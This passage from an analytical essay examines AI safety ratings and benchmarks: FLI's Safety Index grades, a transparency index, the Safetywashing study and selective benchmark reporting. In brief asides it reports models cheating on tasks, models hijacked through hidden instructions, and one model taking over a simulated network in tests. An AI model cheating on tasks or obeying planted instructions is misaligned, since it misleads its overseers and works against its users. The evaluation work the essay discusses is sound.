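| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Scores are rounded down to letter grades. A C+ requires 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 earned a C. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *AI Safety Index* (2025), the company scored 2.31 and received a C+. FLI was inconsistent about this boundary in July, printing a C for OpenAI in its table and a C+ in its text. Rounding also makes the lower rankings look odd. Alibaba Cloud ranks a hundredth of a point below Z.ai, even though it has the same letter grades in five domains and a better one in governance.

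OpenAI lost the plus on its grade by 0.03 points, and differences this small probably mean nothing. FLI keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. If their grades for a company had a standard deviation of half a point, a domain average from seven reviewers would have a standard error of about 0.19. The overall score's standard error would be between 0.08 and 0.19, depending on whether the same reviewers are harsh in every domain.

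### A retreat that barely moved the scores

The first edition, in 2024, covered six companies. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes IEEE Spectrum's report that Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and the others got D+ or lower. The best grade has therefore risen by one step in four editions.

The grades in the July 2026 edition barely reflect its most widely reported finding, which supplied the headline of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to a danger threshold. In some cases they had made a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's overall score fell only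 from 2.67 to 2.66, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-.

The higher grade is defensible, because reviewers also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine and credited its provisions for outside checks. But someone who followed only the letter grades would have concluded that the framework had improved and missed the weakened promise. The large drops in score were at xAI, from 1.17 to 0.65, and DeepSeek, from 1.02 to 0.47. FLI had added two indicators and one reviewer between the editions, which makes small changes even harder to interpret.

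### When the weights decide the winner

Averaging six domains equally is a choice, and a different choice can reverse a ranking. Take two invented companies graded on three of FLI's domains:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B (3.0) | C (2.0) |
| Current harms | F (0.0) | C+ (2.3) |
| Information sharing | A (4.0) | C (2.0) |
| Average with equal weights | 2.33 (C+) | 2.10 (C) |
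| Average when current harms count for half | 1.75 (C-) | 2.15 (C) |

Company A scores higher with equal weights, but Company B scores higher if current harms make up more than about 39% of the total. Both weightings are reasonable, since an investor worried about regulation and a school choosing a chatbot have good reasons to care about different things. The overall letter grade is more misleading for the school, because Company A's C+ doesn't show that the company failed on current harms.

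The real table has a milder case in Meta, which ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall but got a D- for current harms, a full grade below their C-. One reviewer cited children's safety problems that led to a $375 million jury finding against Meta. A school choosing among the three by overall rank would pick Meta, despite its lower grade in the domain that matters most to the school.

### An examiner with a cause

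FLI wants binding rules for AI companies. When it released the winter 2025 grades, its president, Max Tegmark, said that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants" and keep lobbying against safety standards, The American Bazaar reported.

FLI's views also affect what it measures. Its information-sharing indicators include whether a company answered FLI's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could publish everything about its models and still lose credit for not endorsing the statement. That is a disagreement about policy, and reporting it separately would make the grades clearer to readers.

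The safeguards are fairly good. FLI leaves the grading to outsiders chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, uses the same search rules for every company, and publishes about 85 pages of the evidence reviewers saw. It also briefs reviewers on Chinese law so that they don't penalise Chinese companies for working under binding rules instead of voluntary pledges. But reviewers who are independent of the companies may still share FLI's politics. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation.

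A publisher with a stake in the results can still run a sound test. The insurers that fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crash ratings save money when cars injure fewer people, but the institute's engineers crash the cars themselves. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) rely mostly on what companies disclose. FLI acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

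Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit its open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Tegmark replied that FLI had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey and got no answer. Mistral's objection is fair for some indicators, such as the one on stopping customers from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which is very hard once they have the weights. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers, and Z.ai, which also releases open models, answered the survey.

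### From company grades to news about models

Journalists are the most visible users of the grades, and small inaccuracies appear in their coverage. FLI wrote in December 2025 that companies' practices fell "far short of emerging global standards". The headline of The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) dropped "emerging", which made standards still under development sound settled. Fortune ran Kulp's *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (2025) under a headline about Meta, DeepSeek and xAI earning "some of the worst grades possible" on an "existential safety index". But existential safety was one of six domains, and all three companies had a D overall. AFP's story in July 2026 swapped the places of Z.ai and DeepSeek.

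Reading a company's grade as a grade for its products is a more consequential mistake. A caption in The Independent did this when it said that researchers had rated products like ChatGPT and Gemini. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) correctly warned that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. Whistleblower policies and lobbying count towards the grade, and a customer can't learn from either how a chatbot will respond to a suicidal teenager.

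First place can also sound like an endorsement, even with a C+. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) called Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world", citing the expert reviewers. They had said only that it was the best of nine companies, none of which they found adequate. Krishan was criticising Anthropic by contrasting its rank with the reviewers' concern about its military work, but an advertisement could use the same phrase.

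There is little evidence that the grades have changed companies' behaviour. In FLI's press release for the winter edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) counted the participation of five leading companies in the survey as a win for transparency. Five answered again in 2026, but xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. Meta published a more detailed safety framework and rose to fourth place, but American and European legal deadlines were approaching at the same time and may have mattered more to Meta than a D grade.

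### Scoring disclosure

The effect of the Foundation Model Transparency Index is better documented, perhaps because disclosure is easier for companies to deliver. Academics at Stanford and elsewhere score companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about the data, computing power, testing and use of their main models. They designed the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), partly to encourage developers to share more.

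In 2023, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37. The following year, 14 developers filed reports for the index and the average rose to 58. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) described this as a sign that the index, along with other interventions, was improving transparency. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average had fallen to about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

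Changes in method exaggerate both the rise and the decline. In 2024 companies could earn points by submitting information they had never published, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators. This accounted for much of the rise, though it did make new information public. In 2025 the researchers replaced many indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Some of the decline is still real. Six of the companies that were scored in both years did worse in 2025, including Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14. Some companies withheld facts they had once disclosed. AI21 Labs reported its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was among the best.

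Mistral's score on the transparency index helps in assessing its complaint about FLI. Developers of open models tend to do better on the index than developers of closed ones, yet Mistral was among the bottom three. Its low FLI grade is therefore hard to blame entirely on a framework built for closed models.

Legislators have used this index more directly than FLI's. Wan and colleagues report that it was incorporated into work on the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress. It suits legislation because a law can require a company to disclose a fact, and officials can check whether the company did.

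A high transparency score doesn't mean that a model is safe. If two developers publish their jailbreak tests in the same detail, both deserve full marks for disclosure, even if one model refuses nearly all malicious requests and the other answers nearly all of them. A secretive company can also build a well-protected model. IBM's score of 95 means that outsiders can learn a great deal about its models, but they would still have to read what it published to find out whether anything was wrong.

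But safety claims are hard to check without disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This omission affects safety benchmarks as much as coding benchmarks.

### Safety scores that measure ability

Even a test of a model's behaviour can measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing* (July 2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked how many safety benchmarks mostly track how capable a model is. The title refers to presenting capability advances as safety advances.

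The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on its results on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU. They calculated the score using principal component analysis, which finds the single scale along which the models differ most. That scale accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are in the same order, and -100% means they are in reverse order.

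| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answering in ways people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past refusals | -31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | -66.8% |
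| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | -87.5% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA behave like capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability or training compute. More capable models did worse on the tests at the bottom of the table, so a developer could make the same model look safer or more dangerous by choosing which results to publish.

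A score for calibration shows how this can happen. A well-calibrated model that claims to be 70% sure is right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. If a model states confidence c and is right with probability p at that level of confidence, the score splits into two parts:

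Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first part is the calibration error. The second shrinks as a model gets close to answering everything correctly, whether or not it knows its limits. Take three models that each state the same confidence for every answer:

| Model | Correct answers | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Second part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
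| Weak but honest | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Strong and honest | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Strong and overconfident | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The overconfident model gets a much better Brier score than the weak model, even though the weak model is perfectly calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5% across chat models, while calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1%. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model, because accuracy then stays roughly fixed.

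Ren and colleagues also give an example from industry. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions with too little information to answer and another that supplies the missing facts. BBQ's makers included the second set for comparison, and it mainly tests reading. Scores on this second set had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues don't claim that Google meant to mislead anyone, and they note that researchers seeking grants face a similar temptation to describe capability work as safety work.

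One objection is that an improvement in safety can be real whatever caused it. A patient who gets correct medical advice from a more capable model is safer than one who gets a common misconception. Ren and colleagues would answer that developers will make models more capable anyway, so safety researchers should concentrate on problems that capability doesn't solve. That is good advice for allocating research, but it gives "safety" a narrower meaning than most customers would expect. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

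The exact figures in *Safetywashing* are now mainly of historical interest. The most capable models it lists, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, are far behind current systems, and the paper recommends repeating the analysis as training methods change. The benchmarks used in FLI's current-harms grade need the same analysis. One of those benchmark sets comes from the Center for AI Safety, where most of the *Safetywashing* team worked.

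Recent testing supports at least the advice to keep hazards separate. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks that the startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least on tasks, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting hijacking through hidden instructions, with attackers compromising it in 2.3% of cases. A single grade for Google would hide both results. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it has also developed new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for not cheating, but both make highly capable models, so the ranking alone can't show how much of their success comes from safety work.

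### When a grade helps

A grade is useful to people who would otherwise read nothing, and it can embarrass a company into answering questions. Much of a published grade's force comes from the risk of embarrassment, although Tegmark said the purpose of the first edition was "not to shame anybody". Neither use requires much precision. A voter can reasonably conclude from the July table that three companies are well ahead of the rest and that none has a convincing plan for existential safety, and both conclusions would hold under any sensible change of weights.

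People choosing a supplier or writing a rule need the evidence behind a grade. A Future of Life Institute evidence sheet from July 2025 lists more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude Opus 4, with page references. It notes that Meta reported such tests for Llama 4 without quantitative results, and that DeepSeek reported none for R1. Readers can check each of these statements. The sheet also records that Anthropic's card ran to 122 pages and Google's to 17, but page counts are much weaker evidence, since Reed and colleagues found important details missing from both companies' cards that spring.

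Some reporting systems avoid this problem by giving no overall grade. The Future of Life Institute still gives one, but makes the grades behind it fairly easy to find, and even its two-page summary prints all the domain grades. It could go further by publishing the numerical score for each domain and the range of reviewers' grades, without naming the reviewers. Readers could then apply their own weights and see whether a C meant that seven reviewers agreed or that some had given a B and others a D.

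## How common the pattern is, and what drives it

The disputes over Llama 4 and o3 became well known because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often results turn into marketing. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers a year of launches, including the many that nobody complained about.

### A year of launch announcements

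Baack and colleagues picked 11 developers based on their performance on Chatbot Arena and their place in Stanford's AI Index. Seven were Western, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four were Chinese. They recorded every benchmark named in the main announcement for each of 139 model releases in 2025, and found 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release.

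Even the most common test appeared in only 46.8% of announcements. This was AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. The chance that two randomly chosen announcements both include it is about 22%. For the tenth most common test, the chance is about 6%.

These figures show that launch posts are hard to compare, but they are weaker evidence of selective reporting. The sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, which need their own tests. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, and some had little time to be adopted. Baack and colleagues also saw only the results that companies chose to highlight. They think it unlikely that the companies ran no other tests, and they are surely right, but outsiders can't tell whether the missing results were worse or just uninteresting.

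Companies also labeled the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems that its makers describe as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning. xAI first put it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Programming does take reasoning, but someone comparing two companies' "reasoning" scores could easily be comparing different tests, or could count one coding result as evidence of two abilities.

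Companies are also writing more of the benchmarks. Across all 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For those published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. The difference was larger for benchmarks used by Western developers, where industry's share was 52.3% overall and 64.5% for 2025. For benchmarks used by Chinese developers, the academic share was slightly higher for 2025 than overall. In 36 cases, the developer reporting the score had helped create the benchmark. Just over half of those benchmarks dated from 2025, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own.

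Baack and colleagues call this a growing trend, but they have only one year of announcements and infer the change from the benchmarks' publication dates. Companies may take a year or two to notice an academic benchmark, but they can use their own the day it comes out. That delay alone would make company-made benchmarks more common among the recent ones. A second year of announcements would help distinguish a real trend from the effect of the delay.

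### Humanity's Last Exam after the error estimate

Humanity's Last Exam presents its set of very hard academic questions as the final benchmark of its kind. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them (±3.7 points). Baack and colleagues found that over 60% of the announcements' references to the benchmark came after that review. They conclude that criticism of a benchmark has little effect on its popularity.

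FutureHouse's 29% estimate covers only the biology and medicine questions, which make up 11% of the exam, and the chemistry questions, which make up 7%. Errors at that rate would affect about 5% of the whole exam. The mathematics questions, which make up 41%, may not be equally faulty. A developer could therefore reasonably keep using the exam to compare models whose scores are far apart. But a 5% error rate would still matter when comparing models a few points apart, as developers do in the announcements.

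### How far to trust the study

One researcher assigned the benchmarks to categories, and the other two reviewed the choices. Having several people categorize them independently would have been more reliable, but the categories don't affect the counts of how many developers used each test. Baack and colleagues treat SWE-bench Verified as a 2025 benchmark, although OpenAI published it in August 2024. They also write that none of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias, harm or safety. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 announcement did give scores for handling users' emotional reliance, so the researchers either missed these scores or didn't count an internal test as a benchmark. They also left out system cards, where companies usually report safety tests, so their finding is about what companies advertise and is only weak evidence of what companies test.

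The paper discloses that Bohacek used to work for Google DeepMind, one of the 11 developers. The counts are the paper's firmest results. The conclusion that benchmarks in launch posts serve mainly as "flexible narrative devices" is an interpretation of those counts, since the researchers didn't interview anyone who wrote the posts.

### What practitioners learn from scores

For *More than Marketing*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024, mostly readers of such posts. They included academics, engineers, policy researchers, a nurse and a venture capitalist. All of them used benchmarks to compare models.

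The academics mostly took a better score as proof of progress. One team lead said that a paper whose method didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't get published. People in product and policy jobs might reject a model because of a poor score, but they seldom accepted one on a good score alone, and most ran further tests on their own tasks. One engineer gave the example of models that score 70–80% on a legal benchmark, which might be excellent if lawyers score 60% but unacceptable if the work requires 99%.

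The interviews also contain good examples of diagnostic use. A scientist who tests models for safety described colleagues who saw a score drop, traced it to a mistake and reversed the change. He said the developers "just want a single number to optimize", but his team rarely reports one number because an improvement on one measure often comes with a decline on another.

The venture capitalist was the harshest, saying that "public benchmarking has become like propaganda". But when the researchers coded the transcripts, they marked ten passages as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing a result that influenced a decision, and two as describing a result that made no difference. These are counts of passages, so several could come from one person.

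People may also like to think that marketing doesn't sway them, and Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees might have wanted to appear competent. Most of them were specialists who build or test models. A company's purchasing department or a legislator may rely on published scores much more, as the survey of chief information officers that Ganhotra cites suggests. Still, the specialists' view has held up. According to Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, the differences in headline scores between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, launched in the same week of February 2026, were tiny and didn't show which model to use, and users found the real differences by working with the models.

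Companies keep publishing scores that specialists learn little from, which Hardy and colleagues explain with a standard theory of how people adopt technology. Benchmarks are easy to run and everyone expects to see them, which is enough to keep them in use even when few people find them informative. One doctoral student used several well-known tests "because everyone uses them". Developers also invite suspicion when they leave out a familiar test, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4o post.

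### The cases compared

The table gives o3 and GPT-6 Astra a row each, because OpenAI ran the first test and ARC Prize the second.

| Case | Who made the result | Who promoted it | What got lost | Who found the problem | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena | Voters on the site, using a version Meta supplied | Meta | The public couldn't download the version that ranked second | Outside testers | LMArena updated its policies and ranked the downloadable version |
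| o3 on FrontierMath | OpenAI | OpenAI | The lower-bound score, and OpenAI's funding and access | Epoch AI and forum users | Epoch promised to disclose funding and later withheld some problems |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize | OpenAI | The rivals had used a different harness | ARC Prize and reporters | The leaderboard labels each harness |
| SWE-bench | Developers and independent testers | Developers | Many tasks were faulty, and models had seen some answers | OpenAI, a forum author and academic teams | OpenAI dropped Verified and withdrew its advice to use Pro |
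| METR's time horizons | METR | Forecasters, investors and journalists | The 50% success rate and the wide margins | METR and outside critics | METR published three estimates for one model and added harder tasks |
| DeepSeek | CAISI | The US Commerce Secretary | DeepSeek nearly matched US models in some fields | Policy analysts, an open-model developer and the trade press | CAISI fixed its next test suite in advance |
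| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, then AISI | Anthropic | Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills | Outside critics and Epoch AI | Outsiders tested the claims, but Anthropic set no measurable standard for release |
| AI Safety Index | Reviewers chosen by the Future of Life Institute | The institute and newspapers | The grades rate companies, and the domains differ | Trade press | Little, since the institute still gives one overall letter |

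In about half of the rows, the person who promoted the result had not produced it. The organisations that ran those tests had usually published the caveats from the start, but the promoters left them out. CAISI disclaimed any general ranking in the same report that Lutnick used to announce American dominance, and ARC Prize released both of Astra's scores together. Better testing would not have helped much in these cases, because the problem began when somebody quoted the result.

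Some corrections came much faster than others. Readers could find Astra's lower score on launch day, and they learned about Meta's two versions of Maverick within about two days. The public waited four months for an independent score for o3. SWE-bench Verified was in use for 18 months before OpenAI documented how many of its tasks were faulty. Flaws in a test are harder to spot than a mismatch between two scores because people have to read hundreds of tasks to find them.

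### Seven ways a result becomes an advertisement

Selecting results after the fact requires no false numbers. If two models are equally good and luck decides which wins each of 20 tests, each will win about ten. Both developers can publish an accurate table in which their own model wins every row. CAISI's two-panel figure on DeepSeek V4 came close to this. Chatbot Arena allowed selection among models as well as tests, because Meta could test many private variants and reveal only one. Whoever selects the results has to see them first, but may only be looking for the most interesting ones.

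Training towards the test can be deliberate, accidental or a side effect of making a model useful. The contamination of SWE-bench probably came from fixes that were already online, and METR's tasks resemble work that companies train their models to do anyway.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to measure how much of a model's advantage comes from such preparation. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model, with versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. In the published results, those versions beat the original by about 27 points on average. They then gave every model the same short preparation. Each model was first trained on one question with a known answer. It then answered the test questions repeatedly, without seeing the correct answers, and received a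 reward whenever it gave its own most common answer to that question. After this preparation, the gap almost vanished.

Their explanation is that the original model could already do most of the mathematics but was unfamiliar with the task. The models did equally well on questions left out of the preparation, so they had probably not just adapted to particular questions. One version, distilled from DeepSeek's much stronger R1, kept its lead, so some training does add ability. The experiment covers small models, and the result may not apply to the largest ones. Customers also use a model as it comes, so one that can already handle a task is more useful to them, even if a rival could catch up after some preparation.

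Extra computing power raised o3's score, and a different harness raised Astra's. Such favourable conditions can be expensive to arrange. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, an earlier version of ARC Prize's puzzles. Testers choose these conditions deliberately, often for the good reason that they want to know the most a model can do. Comparing the result with rivals' scores is misleading when the rivals weren't tested under similarly favourable conditions. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the temptation is instead to choose conditions that keep the score low.

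Claims that go beyond what a test measures often start with the people who wrote the test. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure, or no definition, and nearly half came without any argument or evidence that they measured it. Baack and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the five most popular tests of general knowledge. GPQA Diamond was intended for research on how people can check answers they could not have produced themselves, and 90% of its questions are in chemistry and physics. A marketing team that presents a GPQA score as graduate-level reasoning extends a claim that was already vague. Lutnick's "American AI dominates" went further beyond its evidence, but enthusiasm could explain either overstatement.

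Caveats also disappear as results are retold, usually without anyone deciding to remove them. Writers repeated METR's time horizon without its success rate, and reported OpenAI's figure for a selected group of SWE-bench tasks as a figure for the whole benchmark. Each writer shortens the previous version and has no particular reason to restore what earlier writers cut. The SWE-bench error made the benchmark look worse than it was, so these distortions don't always help the company that published the result.

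An interested party usually controls a test openly, and may not intend the effects of that control. OpenAI had a sensible reason to audit the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had failed, but choosing those tasks could have tilted a rescoring in o3's favour. CAISI's one-sided mandate was public. OpenAI's ownership of the FrontierMath problems is the most serious case because Epoch had agreed to keep OpenAI's role secret.

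Finally, companies publish most results on launch day, when they have had the least time to check them and the most people are reading. The score for Claude Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's Astra post appeared in three versions. One scientist interviewed by Hardy and colleagues described late nights when coworkers responded to a disappointing score by looking for another version of the model to substitute before release. Such changes can improve the product, but they also make it more likely that the released model will differ from the one tested. By the time an outside tester has repeated the evaluation, journalists may be writing about the next launch.

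### How much of this requires intent

Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarking can do harm through "individually defensible practices". They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used the term structural injustice for harms that build up when many people follow accepted rules. Benchmark scores bring prestige, citations and trust, mostly to laboratories that can afford to compete. Those laboratories then have more influence over what everyone else tries to measure.

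The argument fits most of the cases in the table. Broad claims, lost caveats and launch-day haste can all occur without a plan, and contamination can happen without anyone at the company knowing. Selecting results, arranging favourable conditions and paying for a test are deliberate, but a person can do all three without wanting to deceive anybody. The strongest evidence of intent to mislead concerns Llama 4, and it depends on LeCun's account.

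Accepted practice is a weaker excuse when a company could easily have reported its results more honestly. Meta could have published an Arena score for the downloadable version of Maverick. OpenAI could have added a sentence to its footnote explaining that Astra's rivals had run on a different harness. Neither omission proves bad faith, and both companies disclosed part of the truth, but they knew more about their tests than any reader did.

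### What publicity pays for

Good tests are expensive, and companies often pay for them partly because the results will attract attention. OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and hired experienced professionals to write and grade GDPval's tasks, which few universities could have afforded to do. Outsiders have benefited from both. Epoch has used FrontierMath to rank OpenAI's competitors, in one case above OpenAI's own models, and the GDPval researchers published 220 tasks that anyone can use.

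The claim that the tests would not exist without the publicity is harder to support. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified partly for its own safety policy. It also let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and the results were of little use for advertising. Governments can also fund tests. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the most advanced AI could do no better than simple statistical methods on a 1987 speech benchmark run by the US defence research agency DARPA. A company with a product to sell would have had little reason to publish that result, which helped bring on a long decline in funding.

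Competition can also reveal hidden facts. Cohere's researchers investigated Chatbot Arena, and OpenAI investigated ARC Prize's harness, when their own models seemed to be at a disadvantage. Both companies had a commercial reason to complain, and each found something readers needed to know.

But rivals mostly look for errors that hurt them. A developer loses points when a SWE-bench task rejects correct patches, but no competitor gains much by reporting tests so weak that they accept incorrect ones, because that fault raises everyone's score. OpenAI's audits mostly exposed unfair failures, while other researchers looked for undeserved passes.

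Competition has also not kept companies open about themselves. A company may readily expose a rival's weaknesses and still keep quiet about its own training data. Several companies disclosed less to the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025 than in 2024.

### Hardt's case for rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly every complaint about benchmarks but still thinks they have worked. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he explains that models' scores on one test don't carry over to another, even a similar one, but their ranking often does.

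Hardt's evidence comes mostly from image classification. Researchers ranked the popular models on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and got largely the same order as on ImageNet. To test this further, a team built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but was as different as possible in content. They trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same. Years of competition had made the scores a poor measure of how well a model would do elsewhere, but the model that scored higher was usually still the better one. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

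Recent work is consistent with his view. *SHELF* (2026) describes a benchmark of artificial library records and compares 24 models that convert text into numbers for searching and sorting. The models ranked in a similar order on SHELF and on two collections of real texts. Before running most of the comparisons, the researchers recorded that agreement would require a rank correlation of at least 0.6, with the lower end of its margin of error above zero, on at least three of four versions of the task. Few companies advertise library-cataloguing scores, so there was probably less pressure on these scores than on the ones in launch posts.

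Hardt himself thinks the argument is weaker for large language models. The ImageNet models all learned from the same pictures, whereas language models learn from different and mostly undisclosed collections of text. One may therefore have trained far more than another on the kind of task in the test. Hardt compares ranking them to ranking two students when one has crammed for the exam.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt measured the effect across 61 language models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). To compare two rankings they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models:

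τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Zhang (2026) reports an average of 0.52 between benchmarks. Leaving ties aside, that means two benchmarks disagree on the order of 24% of model pairs on average. Many of these disagreements may involve models of nearly equal strength, but those are the models that buyers find hardest to choose between.

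The rankings agreed much better after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task-related data before testing. Wang and Heckel's short preparation serves the same purpose where no suitable training data exists. Both methods suit a company that plans to train a model for its own work. They are less informative for someone who will use a finished chatbot, because they measure what the model could do after training. Outsiders also usually can't retrain a closed model as they like, and many models in launch posts are closed.

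The method can also correct some unfair rejections. Wang and Heckel found that models scored poorly on a benchmark of hospital diagnoses when tested directly, but after preparation one reached accuracy comparable to doctors'. The practitioners Hardy and colleagues interviewed tended to trust low scores more than high ones, but a low score may only mean that the format was new to the model.

Combining many tests in one ranking creates a further difficulty. Suppose a leaderboard orders two models by their average rank across five tasks. Model A beats model B on three tasks and B beats A on two, so A leads. Then somebody adds a weak model, C, which comes last on the first three tasks but lands between B and A on the other two. A's average rank worsens from 1.4 to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads even though neither model's performance has changed.

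| | Rank on each of tasks 1–3 | Rank on each of tasks 4–5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before C joins | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B, before C joins | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A, after C joins | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B, after C joins | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

B overtakes A, although neither model has changed. Hardt explains that economists who study voting have long known about this problem and that no method avoids it completely. The more varied the tasks, the more easily such irrelevant changes can affect the ranking.

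### Do rankings hold up in the cases?

The best evidence for Hardt's view comes from FrontierMath, where the models stayed in broadly the same order after Epoch corrected the faulty problems, although their scores rose. On METR's chart, the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 is so large that no reasonable treatment of the data would put GPT-4 ahead. In CAISI's report of May 2026, GPT-5.5 came first or equal first on all nine benchmarks, so it would have ranked first under any choice of weights.

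Rankings are less reliable when models perform similarly. Identical copies of one Cohere model took different places on Chatbot Arena, and the differences between the leading entries on SWE-bench Verified weren't reliable. Whether DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks above Claude Opus 4.6 depends on which of CAISI's tests is used. Launch posts focus on these small leads because a company rarely needs a benchmark to show that its new model beats one from three years ago.

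A ranking can also mislead because an entry isn't what it appears to be, as with Maverick's second place on Chatbot Arena. The order can also disappear when the test conditions change. If the vendor's claim for Claude Opus 5 is right, Astra's large lead over it on ARC-AGI-3 shrinks to almost nothing once each model has a favourable harness, because the test has no harder games left to separate them.

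Many decisions depend on how well a model performs, not how it ranks. A policy researcher told Hardy and colleagues that benchmarks meant to inform policy require an understanding of "the absolute capabilities, rather than the relative capabilities". A company that needs 98% reliability can't use the best of ten models if all ten fail one time in five. The same applies to dangerous capabilities. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. That result would worry the owners of weakly defended networks just as much if another model had succeeded in four.

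## What a diagnostic report contains

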